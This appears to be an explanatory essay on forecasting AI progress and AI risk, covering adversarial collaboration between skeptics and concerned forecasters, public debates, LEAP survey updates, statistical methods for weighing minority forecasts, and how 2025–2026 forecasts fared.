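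For each group, the most informative question was whether its own peers would change their minds. For the skeptics, it was whether the median XPT superforecaster would put AI extinction at 5% or more by 2030. For the concerned, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say their estimate of the risk had halved. The second question was not at all informative for the median skeptic. One skeptic, Gus, explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me," so a change in their views might not be a reason to change his own.

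Distrust is probably the clearest reason Aumann's theorem didn't apply here. Participants could describe the other side's reasoning accurately and still not trust it. Different starting points also mattered, and the study can't show how much each factor contributed.

Personality may also explain some of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that skeptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and communicated more by email, and suggested that they might be more conscientious. Some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. Nobody measured either trait, and a difference in either would not show which group is right about AI.

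The project's journal paper, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), refers in its subtitle to "the limits of adversarial collaboration." That fits the results, although one project with 22 carefully chosen people can't show how far those limits extend.

### What has happened to the cruxes

Most of the project's cruxes, including the METR question, don't resolve until 2030. One topic on the list, whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems, has already seen dramatic progress. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. In 2023 the median skeptic had given the mathematics question a 20% chance of resolving positively by 2030, and the median concerned participant only 10%, so the skeptics were less surprised.

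This achievement was historic, but it probably did little to change the argument about risk. In 2023 the median concerned participant expected to put the risk at 20% if AI solved such problems and at about 24% if it didn't. For the skeptics, the figures were 0.12% and 0.10%.

The answer to the question about alignment researchers looks unlikely to be yes, judging by one of the five. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control one. He doesn't give a new probability for 2100, but these views suggest he is still worried.

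It is harder to tell whether the two sides as a whole have moved. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period, the XPT's definition of a catastrophe. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. The XPT's AI experts had said 12% without any condition. These forecasts show no sign that experts have become more worried, but LEAP's panel includes economists and others who might never have been as worried as the XPT's AI specialists.

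LEAP's experts and superforecasters made similar forecasts about smaller harms. The experts gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the superforecasters gave 70%. Both groups also gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

Soon after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute didn't count this as a yes, because the models had already been released. The same thing could easily happen to the METR question. If a model shows only two of the three abilities, or shows all three only in a laboratory, the official answer could be no even though both sides learn a good deal. Asking the original 22 participants for new forecasts would be a better test of whether their views have changed than waiting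 for the cruxes to resolve.

### Disagreeing in public

Public debates are a looser kind of adversarial collaboration. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, have held several. They were guests on Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024), a podcast whose hosts look for common ground without trying to force agreement. They met again on Bankless' *LIMITLESS* (2025) to debate "runaway superintelligence or normal technology."

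By then each had co-written a well-known account of the future. Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years and then improves extremely fast. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. The two teams later published a joint statement agreeing that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds strong AGI, that strong AGI wouldn't be normal if it arrived soon, and that alignment is unsolved.

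That agreement makes the dispute easier to resolve. If both teams accept that strong AGI in the near future would transform the world, much of their remaining disagreement is about whether it will arrive that soon, which they can settle by waiting. The dispute in the 2023 project was harder to resolve because participants often disagreed about what an event would mean even if it happened.

A November 2026 debate between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, took a similar course. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, had expected more conflict. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, summarizes their main disagreement as how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

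In the transcript, Erdil gives a slightly different estimate, a 10–20% chance of a *software-only singularity* in the next three years. In this scenario, AIs use a fixed supply of computing power so much more efficiently that AI research speeds up enormously, perhaps to ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot.

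*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the premises behind such debates into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how much faster AI research would go once AI does it, which is largely a causal question. Kokotajlo first had to correct Patel, who had introduced him as believing that AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo said his actual claim was that people will probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially.

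Odds of 1 to 4 and even odds differ by only a factor of four, while the medians in the adversarial collaboration differed by a factor of about 200. The two men agreed that a fourfold difference isn't huge, and that on either view society needs a serious plan. They also agreed that the US should stop antagonizing China if safe superintelligence will require a global treaty. They did not resolve another crux, which was how well much more powerful AIs would treat people and whether the fairly pleasant behavior of today's AIs is any evidence of that.

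Erdil seems to have moved closer to Kokotajlo over time. A section of his earlier interview with Patel is titled "AGI will take another 3 decades." Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* describes Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu as expecting dates of 2045 or later and finding an intelligence explosion implausible. Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040. These may not be forecasts of the same event, so the size of the change is uncertain. Nobody recorded either man's probabilities just before and after the debate, so we can't tell whether the debate itself changed their views.

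Their main question, whether an intelligence explosion will happen before 2029, will at least have an answer by then, and one of them will have to revise his view substantially.

### Nine months of news

LEAP gives a better measure of how forecasts change when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, its panelists estimated how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. They used forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9.

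The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took both surveys. Over those nine months, 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast, 15% (about 40 people) raised theirs by more than a point, and 11% (about 29) lowered theirs by more than a point. If moves of that size were equally likely in either direction, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in five, so these figures alone are weak evidence of a general rise.

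The averages, which also include smaller changes, show a clearer pattern.

| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. In 2025 superforecasters most often chose a "technology of the decade," like credit cards. By 2026 they most often chose a "technology of the century," like electricity, which was also the experts' most common choice. The gap narrowed because both groups moved in the same direction and the superforecasters moved further.

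Over the same months, the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. The public lived through the same advances in AI but raised its forecast less, perhaps because it followed the news less closely or expected AI's abilities to matter less in everyday life.

Disagreement narrowed more over nine months of new evidence than over eight weeks of debate, but the comparison isn't fair. LEAP's two expert groups were never far apart on this question, whereas the institute picked the 2023 participants because they disagreed so strongly. The institute also publishes LEAP's results, so some superforecasters may have changed their forecasts because they had seen the experts' answers. Asking panelists why they changed their answers, and whether they had read the earlier results, would help separate the effect of new evidence from that of other people's opinions.

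## When a minority forecast carries information

A few forecasters may remain as far from everyone else after debate and news as they were at the start, and survey readers must then decide how seriously to take them. A *minority forecast* is one in the outer tenth of a panel's answers, or one held by a small distinct cluster. People often defend such forecasts by noting that outsiders have been right before. In 2006 the economist Nouriel Roubini told an audience at the International Monetary Fund that the United States faced a housing bust and a nasty recession. *That guy who called the big one?* (Keohane, 2011) describes how listeners dismissed him as a crank but treated him as a prophet a year later.

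### The premise that needs evidence

Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. In the past, a minority predicted something that most experts thought unlikely, and it happened.
2. Minority forecasts come true more often than the panel's pooled probability implies.
3. Today's minority resembles the minorities that were right.
4. So the event that today's minority predicts is more likely than the panel's pooled forecast suggests.

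Stories of experts ignoring outsiders who turned out to be right are easy to find and show very little. Suppose a panel's pooled forecast gives each of 100 unrelated events a 10% chance, while a few panelists call every one of them likely. If the pooled forecast is right, about ten of the events will happen, and each will produce a true story about ignored outsiders, even though the outsiders knew nothing that the pooled forecast had missed. If 25 happen, the panel should have given the outsiders more weight. We can't distinguish these two cases from the stories alone, because the stories leave out the events that didn't happen.

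The second premise is therefore the one that needs evidence, which has to be a count of all the minority's forecasts, including the failures.

Most panels also have a minority at each end. In ESPAI, for example, some respondents gave full automation of labor an even chance within 20 years, and others put that date at least 200 years away. If the median turns out to be too early or too late, one of these groups will look farsighted. Past cases of outsiders being right don't help us choose between them.

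### Why a minority might know more

Some people have seen evidence that others haven't. An engineer at an AI company, for example, may know of the company's unpublished test results. Such evidence probably explains few of the minority forecasts in LEAP, where industry staff answered much like the other experts, though most of those staff worked outside the leading companies.

A minority may also have a better model of how the evidence fits together, and which model is better can change. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen (2014) simulated 90 forecasters predicting 60 events from two clues. A third used only the first clue, a third only the second, and a third both. Both clues mattered for the first 20 events, only the first for the next 20, and only the second for the last 20. In those last 20, the forecasters who used only the second clue became the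 largest group among those who improved the crowd's forecast. A model that has done badly for years can become the right one when the subject changes, though its supporters could claim at any time that this has happened.

The majority may also contain far fewer independent judgments than its size suggests. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) reviews research finding that when people can see one another's predictions, their answers become more alike and the crowd can become less accurate. Suppose 90 members of a panel repeat a date from one famous report and ten work out their own. The 90 then represent one independent judgment, while the other ten may represent ten. The same check applies to the minority, which may also amount to a single opinion if its members all read the same few blogs.

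### Why it might not

Every panel has a most extreme tenth of forecasts, even if its members all have the same information and differ only through carelessness. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) finds that the errors in experts' single-number forecasts have very fat tails, so wild answers are common.

People who often disagree with others are also less accurate on average. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, studied 90 people who had forecast 94 geopolitical events. The rank correlation between how often people agreed with the others and how often they were right was 0.84. If two people's errors are unrelated and they are right with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, they agree on a yes-or-no question with probability

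$$p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

Someone who is right 80% of the time agrees with a colleague who is right 70% of the time on 62% of questions, while someone who is right 60% of the time agrees with that colleague on only 54%. Good forecasters agree more often because they share the right answers, whereas the mistakes of poor forecasters differ.

If the colleague is right only 40% of the time, the better forecaster agrees with them less often than the worse one does (44% compared with 48%). The rule therefore works only where the typical person beats chance. Kurvers and colleagues also found that it failed on the questions that most people got wrong. Habitual dissent is generally a bad sign, but it doesn't show whether a dissenter is right about AI, where different groups of experts have made the same errors.

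A field can also hold a minority view because people who already held that view were more likely to join. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 researchers think an AI catastrophe is likely. Half of them go into AI safety research, compared with 2% of the other 950. The new field has 44 members, and 25 of them (57%) think catastrophe is likely before they have learned anything from the work. Safety researchers may still know more than others about the risk, but their higher estimates alone don't show that they do.

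Some forecasters also gain from being noticed. Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, cite research suggesting that professionals have incentives to make more extreme forecasts than they would if only accuracy mattered. A forecaster who matches the consensus can't win a contest outright. Houck, in *Evaluating the Rationality of the Forecasts of The Wall Street Journal's Panel*, reports a 2002 finding by Lamont that forecasters often strayed further from the consensus as they became older and more established, perhaps because a miss would hurt them less. These incentives should be weaker in an anonymous survey than in a newspaper column.

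### One spectacular success

A successful prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang showed this in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and data from the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists. According to Keohane, the survey data covered about 50 economists from July 2002 to July 2005. Denrell and Fang called a forecast extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average. The economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes had worse overall records, and the one with the most successful extreme forecasts had by far the worst overall record.

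Sung Won Sohn, then the head of a financial company, raised his forecasts of growth and inflation for 2005 after visiting a firm that couldn't make enough $250 jeans to meet demand. He was right and came first in that year's survey. In the two previous years he had come 43rd and 49th out of 55.

People who weigh all the evidence probably make few extreme predictions, because extreme outcomes are rare. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, people who overreact to what they see make such predictions more often, so they also make more of the successful ones. Cochrane (2014) quotes a *New Yorker* article with an example from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on political experts. Those who foresaw the breakup of Yugoslavia also expected civil wars in Hungary and Romania that never happened.

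The *Brier score* is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Suppose three people forecast ten rare events, one of which happens.

| Forecaster | Score on the event that happens | Average score on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 90% | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Always says 10% | 0.81 | 0.09 |
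| Says 50% for two events, including the one that happens, and 2% for the others | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Anyone who judges the three forecasters only by the event that happened will pick the first, who is by far the worst. The third is the best, and the only one with any information about which event is coming, but would get little credit afterward because they said only 50%.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, found the same pattern in a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information. The other had the same information but added a large constant to every forecast. The average squared error over all outcomes was 0.67 for the first and 6.96 for the second. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the biased forecaster had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. Lerch and colleagues explain that sorting by the forecast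 instead of the outcome avoids this problem. In the table above, that means grouping the ten occasions when the first forecaster there said 90%. Only one of those events happened.

Denrell and Fang's field evidence covers only about three years of surveys, and their definition of "extreme" is mild, since a 3% inflation forecast would qualify if the average were 2.5%. It also doesn't show that everyone who calls a crisis correctly is a poor forecaster. Keohane lists several of Roubini's later misses, such as a prediction that oil would stay below $40 a barrel throughout 2009, when it ended the year at almost $80. But a critic chose these misses, so they are no better as evidence than a hit chosen by an admirer.

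### Weighting people by what they add

A full track record can show whether a dissenter is worth including. Budescu and Chen measure each person's *contribution*, which is how much the crowd's average forecast gets better or worse when that person is included. If $S_i$ is the crowd's score on event $i$ and $S_i^{-j}$ is its score without person $j$, the contribution over $N_j$ events is

$$C_j = \frac{1}{N_j}\sum_i \left(S_i - S_i^{-j}\right).$$

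For yes-or-no events, their score is 100 minus 100 times the Brier score, so higher is better. Suppose two people give an event a 20% chance and a third gives it 80%. The mean is 40% with the dissenter and 20% without. If the event happens, including the dissenter raises the score from 36 to 64, a contribution of +28. If it doesn't, the score falls from 96 to 84, a contribution of −12. Over many such events, the dissenter helps if more than 30% of them happen, which is halfway between the two means. This is an exact version of the second premise, since a dissenter who says 80% can be badly overconfident and still improve the pool.

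Budescu and Chen tested the method on a website where volunteers forecast current events. They dropped everyone with a negative contribution and weighted the rest by the size of their contributions. Of 420 people who had forecast at least ten of the 104 events, 220 had positive contributions. The weighted forecast closed 28% of the distance between the simple mean's score and a perfect score. Weighting people by their own past scores did worse than the simple mean. Most people do well on easy questions and badly on hard ones, so those scores are a poor guide to who knows something that the others don't.

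The improvement was 39% on 90 later events, with weights based only on questions that had already been resolved. But the method did worse than the simple mean on the 16 economic events. When applied to professional forecasts for the euro area, it helped with inflation, but on GDP growth even the weighted forecast scored worse than giving every outcome the same probability. Chen notes in slides about the method that it works best when there is expertise in the crowd, and there seems to have been little expertise on growth.

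The inflation forecasts also qualify Denrell and Fang's result, because they show that a person with a poor overall record can still contribute useful information. Of the 76 forecasters with at least ten predictions, 15 scored worse on average than equal guessing but still had positive contributions overall. They tended to do well in some periods and badly in others.

Skill did not transfer well even between inflation and growth, two closely related subjects. Of the forecasters, 27% had positive contributions to both, 32% had negative contributions to both, and 41% had one of each. If the two were unrelated, about half would have had one of each. This is a reason for caution about the third premise. Being right about AI's progress in coding may be weak evidence that a forecaster is right about the risk of extinction, because those subjects are much less closely related than inflation and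 growth.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Contribution weighting needs resolved questions, meaning ones whose outcomes are known, and a survey about 2100 has none. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a method that needs no track record. For a yes-or-no question, the analyst takes four steps:

1. Ask each person for an answer.
2. Ask each person what percentage of the others will say yes.
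3. Average these predictions.
4. Choose "yes" if more people said yes than the average prediction, and "no" if fewer did.

The method chooses the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one more people give than respondents predicted, whether or not it is the majority's. Prelec and colleagues asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, probably because they knew it as a large historic city. Those who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg. People who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be outnumbered. The average prediction for "yes" was therefore higher than its actual share, so the method correctly chose "no."

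To see why this works, let $a$ be the share of people who would say yes if "yes" were correct, and $b$ the smaller share who would say yes if it weren't. Someone who thinks "yes" is correct with probability $q$ should predict a share of $qa + (1-q)b$. Panelists' forecasts of LEAP's vote follow the same formula. Every prediction lies between $b$ and $a$, so the average does too, which *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) states as a theorem. The actual share is $a$ if "yes" is correct and $b$ if it isn't, so it is above the average prediction in the first case and below it in the second.

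Asking people how sure they are can't replace the second step. Koriat (2012) found in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* that people's confidence depends on how widely others share their answer, not on whether it is correct. Prelec and colleagues describe two model questions on which even ideal reasoners cast the same votes with the same confidence, although the correct answers differ.

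| | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania | Columbia, South Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the share who say yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

Both answers in the last row are correct. Only the predictions about other people distinguish the two questions.

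In experiments with 490 questions, the method made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48% fewer on state capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge. Other participants priced modern art or diagnosed skin lesions from photographs. The art questions show how a majority can be wrong without anyone copying. Professionals know that most works sell for under $30,000, so they tend to guess low when they don't recognize one. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time, because the vote counts the same background knowledge once for each person.

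Some of the questions were unusually favorable to the method. Every question about capitals named the state's largest city, which is a tempting wrong answer. The researchers also used pilot surveys to choose a set of general knowledge questions on which the majority would be wrong about half the time. A method that can overrule the majority is much less useful on questions that most people get right.

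### When nobody knows the answer yet

Prelec and colleagues proved only that the "surprisingly popular" method selects the answer that best fits the respondents' evidence. Someone in a large panel will know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, but nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, tested the method on future events. The table compares the percentage of correct predictions with that of the statistical forecasting site FiveThirtyEight.

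| Events and forecasters | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all students | 53.9 | 51.4 | 62.0 |
| The same games, students with the best football quiz scores | 59.0 | 60.2 | 62.0 |
| 110 US election races, all online workers | 79.1 | 80.0 | 86.4 |
| The same races, workers with the best politics quiz scores | 79.6 | 82.7 | 86.4 |
| 465 basketball games, mainly knowledgeable fans | 65.9 | 67.3 | 68.2 |

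Among the three knowledgeable groups, the method got about 12 more of the 791 predictions right than a majority vote did. Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. The results also depended on how they identified the experts. Among people who merely rated themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics, the method was less accurate than a majority vote (72% compared with 77%).

An opinion can also be surprisingly popular because people keep it to themselves. Suppose 30% of researchers expect human-level AI within five years, but most of them don't say so for fear of looking foolish. Their colleagues might guess that only 10% hold this view. The method would then choose the minority's view, even though the minority has no special evidence. If respondents know how the method works, they can also help their preferred answer by predicting that few others will choose it. To discourage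 this, Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people for accurate predictions and honest answers.

The method compares people's present answers with predictions of those same answers. LEAP's question about how its panel will vote in 2030 doesn't provide this data, because the panelists will cast those votes after seeing what happened. ESPAI or LEAP could collect both by adding one question, such as "What share of respondents will give this at least a 50% chance?" The result would help show whether a minority has noticed something, but it wouldn't justify replacing the pooled forecast.

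### A checklist for judging a minority

These questions can help before anyone knows the outcome:

- How did you choose this minority? Set a rule in advance, such as the outer tenth at each end, so that you don't just pick the outsiders who have become famous.
- How did all their earlier forecasts turn out? On 20 unrelated questions to which the panel gave a 10% chance, luck alone produces at least three hits about a third of the time, but at least five only about 4% of the time.
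- Were those forecasts about the same subject, and over a similar length of time?
- What do they know that the others don't? If they can name a fact that most of the panel hasn't heard, tell the panel and see whether its forecasts move. If the panel already knows it, the disagreement is about how to interpret it.
- Do they know how unusual their view is? People who knew about Harrisburg expected to be outnumbered. A minority that thinks most experts agree with it may not have noticed why they don't.
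- How many people on each side worked out their own answer?
- Did they hold this view before they studied the subject, and would a bold forecast bring them attention, money or status?

If the minority has no track record and the other answers are unclear, there is little reason to move the pooled probability toward its forecast. Preparing for what it predicts may still be worthwhile if preparing takes little effort and being unprepared would do great harm.

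## How minority forecasts have fared

Enough AI forecasts have come due since 2025 to check how accurate some minority forecasts were. A fair check requires choosing the minority by a rule before anyone knows the outcome and counting all its forecasts, including the misses. LEAP publishes quartiles, so on its questions the minority has to be defined as the top or bottom quarter of the panel instead of the top or bottom tenth.

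The check should also score each person's whole distribution. LEAP asks for percentiles, and Murphy and colleagues describe the rule it uses to score them. Suppose a forecaster's percentile $\tau$ (0.25, 0.5 or 0.75) is $q$ and the outcome is $y$. The penalty is

$$\tau\,(y-q)\ \text{ if } y \ge q, \qquad (1-\tau)\,(q-y)\ \text{ if } y < q.$$

One LEAP question was about FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of original problems that usually take expert mathematicians hours or days. For the best AI score by the end of 2025, the typical expert gave 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of 23.3%, 31% and 41.3%. The result was 40.7%, so the three penalties are 4.4, 4.9 and 0.2, or about 9.4 in total. A more confident forecaster with the same middle estimate, who gave 30%, 31% and 32%, would have a total of 14.1. The typical member of the public, who gave 20%, 27% and 35%, has a total of 16.3. A forecaster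 whose middle estimate is wrong can therefore receive a smaller penalty for having expressed uncertainty.

### The Millennium Prize question

The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one before AI became involved. In 2025 LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve one, or substantially help solve one, by 2030. The median expert said 20.4% and the median superforecaster 20.5%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The top quarter of experts gave at least 50%.

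AI has since solved two Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next day with several proof-checking programs.

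The top quarter of forecasters did better than the median, but even they were probably surprised by the timing. The first solution came about a fifth of the way from the survey to the end of 2030. If forecasters had spread their probability evenly over that period, someone who gave a 20% chance of a solution by the end of 2030 would have given about a 4% chance of one this early, and someone who gave 50% would have given about 10%.

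One success is also modest evidence about whom to trust. Suppose you were equally inclined to believe two forecasters, one who gave an event a 20% chance and one who gave it 50%. If the event happens, your confidence should shift to about 29% in the first and 71% in the second, which still leaves plenty of room for the possibility that the second was lucky.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and one of LEAP's authors, gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He began with the discouraging history that the problems had been open for roughly a century on average and only one had been solved. The strongest influence on his forecast was a public remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one. Mayland had to decide whether Hassabis was exaggerating. He suspected that some of the people who gave 20% had never seen the remark,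 in which case the minority had extra information. Hassabis was about right on the date, although a different company solved one first.

Mayland also took the rules into account. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute does, and the institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. He therefore gave 2027 only a 2% chance. That forecast will almost certainly score very well, even though AI solved two of the problems before 2027 began.

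The rules could reverse the result for 2030 as well. If the institute recognizes a solution by then, the majority's forecast of 20% gets a Brier score of 0.64 and the minority's forecast of 50% gets 0.25, which is better. If recognition slips into 2031, the scores are 0.04 and 0.25, and the majority does better. A delay is quite possible, because the institute took seven years to recognize the proof of the Poincaré conjecture. Scoring the forecasts by when the problem is solved, rather than when the institute recognizes the solution, would better show which group understood AI.

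### How few people expected it

Other forecasters were further off. In the December 2024 ESPAI round, the median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. That was about 30 years away, but it took less than two. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on LEAP's panel, had given only a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027. He thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

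Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted anything like the progress AI made in mathematics in 2026. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy."

Seventeen people on the forecasting site Metaculus answered *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Their median date was December 2035, and they gave a 26.5% chance of this happening before 2030. That probability is slightly higher than LEAP's median for 2030, although Metaculus's conditions are stricter in some ways.

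Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows that Metaculus's forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was in the 2040s in July and about 2035 just before the proof was announced. Many users don't return to update their answers, so a fresh forecast would probably have been somewhat earlier. OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts on October 6, each solving a well-known open problem, but Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, still describes the November proof as a huge surprise.

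Forecasters then seem to have overcorrected. Within about a week, a real-money prediction market on whether someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 went from 5% to over 50%. P versus NP, another of the Millennium problems, asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but the jump was an overreaction.

### FrontierMath and other measures of ability

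LEAP asked about FrontierMath for three dates, which allows a closer look at positions within the panel. The table combines forecasts from Murphy and colleagues with results from Todd and, for the end of 2025, from the research group Epoch AI.

| Forecast for | Public's median | Experts' median | A quarter of experts gave at least | Best actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 27% | 31% | 37.5% | 41% |
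| End of 2027 | 38% | 55% | 70% | 94% by September 2026 |
| End of 2030 | 50% | 75% | 90% | 94% by September 2026 |

The result for the end of 2025 was higher than three-quarters of the experts' central estimates. Any optimist who forecast more than 50% still did worse than the median expert, who was off by about 10 percentage points. By September 2026, nearly everyone's forecasts for the later dates were too low. About 23% of experts expected a score of at least 90% by 2030. They were right about the level, but most of them probably expected it to take longer.

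The high forecasters mostly reasoned from public data. Several pointed out that AI scores on an older mathematics test had risen from 7% to 90% between 2021 and 2024, and that AI systems beat most benchmarks within a few years of their release. Low forecasters more often thought that the fastest progress was over or that good training problems were scarce. One mathematician doubted that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics, calling them "linguistic pattern-replication machines." The high forecasters seem to have had a better model of AI progress rather than secret information, since everyone on the panel could see the same history.

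Forecasts of programming ability were also too low. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult competition problems, Todd forecast that AI would score 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast of experts, superforecasters and the public, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. METR measures the longest software task that AI completes with 80% success. Most people expected this to be about three hours by the end of 2026, but AI reached that length in the spring of that year. Todd had forecast six hours, with a range of about five to nine, and in October considered this on track.

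Superforecasters have not always been more cautious than experts about AI progress. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, they expected AI to beat superforecasters' 2024 score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, by 2028. Experts said 2030 and the public said 2033. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI was probably level with skilled human forecasters on the test. Although matching human forecasters is not the same as beating them, 2028 looks the closest of the three dates.

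Many superforecasters who gave early dates thought that the test favored AI, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). The test has many questions about weather, sports and finance, and so many AI systems take it that one could pass by luck. These forecasters may have been right about the date because of the test's design, while doubting that AI would forecast politics well. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and has a stake in this interpretation. AI systems have also done well elsewhere, holding half of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament in August 2026.

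### Revenue, jobs and everyday use

Forecasts of AI's commercial success were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) of $90 billion by the end of 2026. Todd reports that the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%.

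Forecasts about the whole economy have been much more accurate. Most people, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds that it hasn't had one. His median forecast for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may prove too high. So someone who correctly predicted fast progress in mathematics because they expected everything to speed up would have been wrong about economic growth.

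Todd blames his low forecasts partly on often choosing a figure halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress would last, so this was a reasonable way to handle the uncertainty, but it guaranteed that his forecasts would be too low if it did.

His scorecard covers a small set of questions that he chose after seeing many of the results. Of the five formal LEAP forecasts he counts, three results fell within his ranges and two were far above them. This is good evidence that people underestimated AI's abilities over about 18 months, but weaker evidence that any particular group's forecasts will keep being too slow.

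### A crowd that already expected fast progress

The AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, surveyed 421 people around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI published the results. Respondents found the survey mostly through social media and a newsletter, and their views were unusual among AI researchers. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

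| Outcome by the end of 2025 | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research tasks (1 is the expert reference score) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple office tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
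| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The group generally did well on benchmarks, but it overestimated public concern about technology and underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey's starting figure for revenue was out of date, but that explains only part of the error. Even tripling a more accurate figure of $6.4 billion gives only about $19 billion, while actual revenue nearly quintupled.

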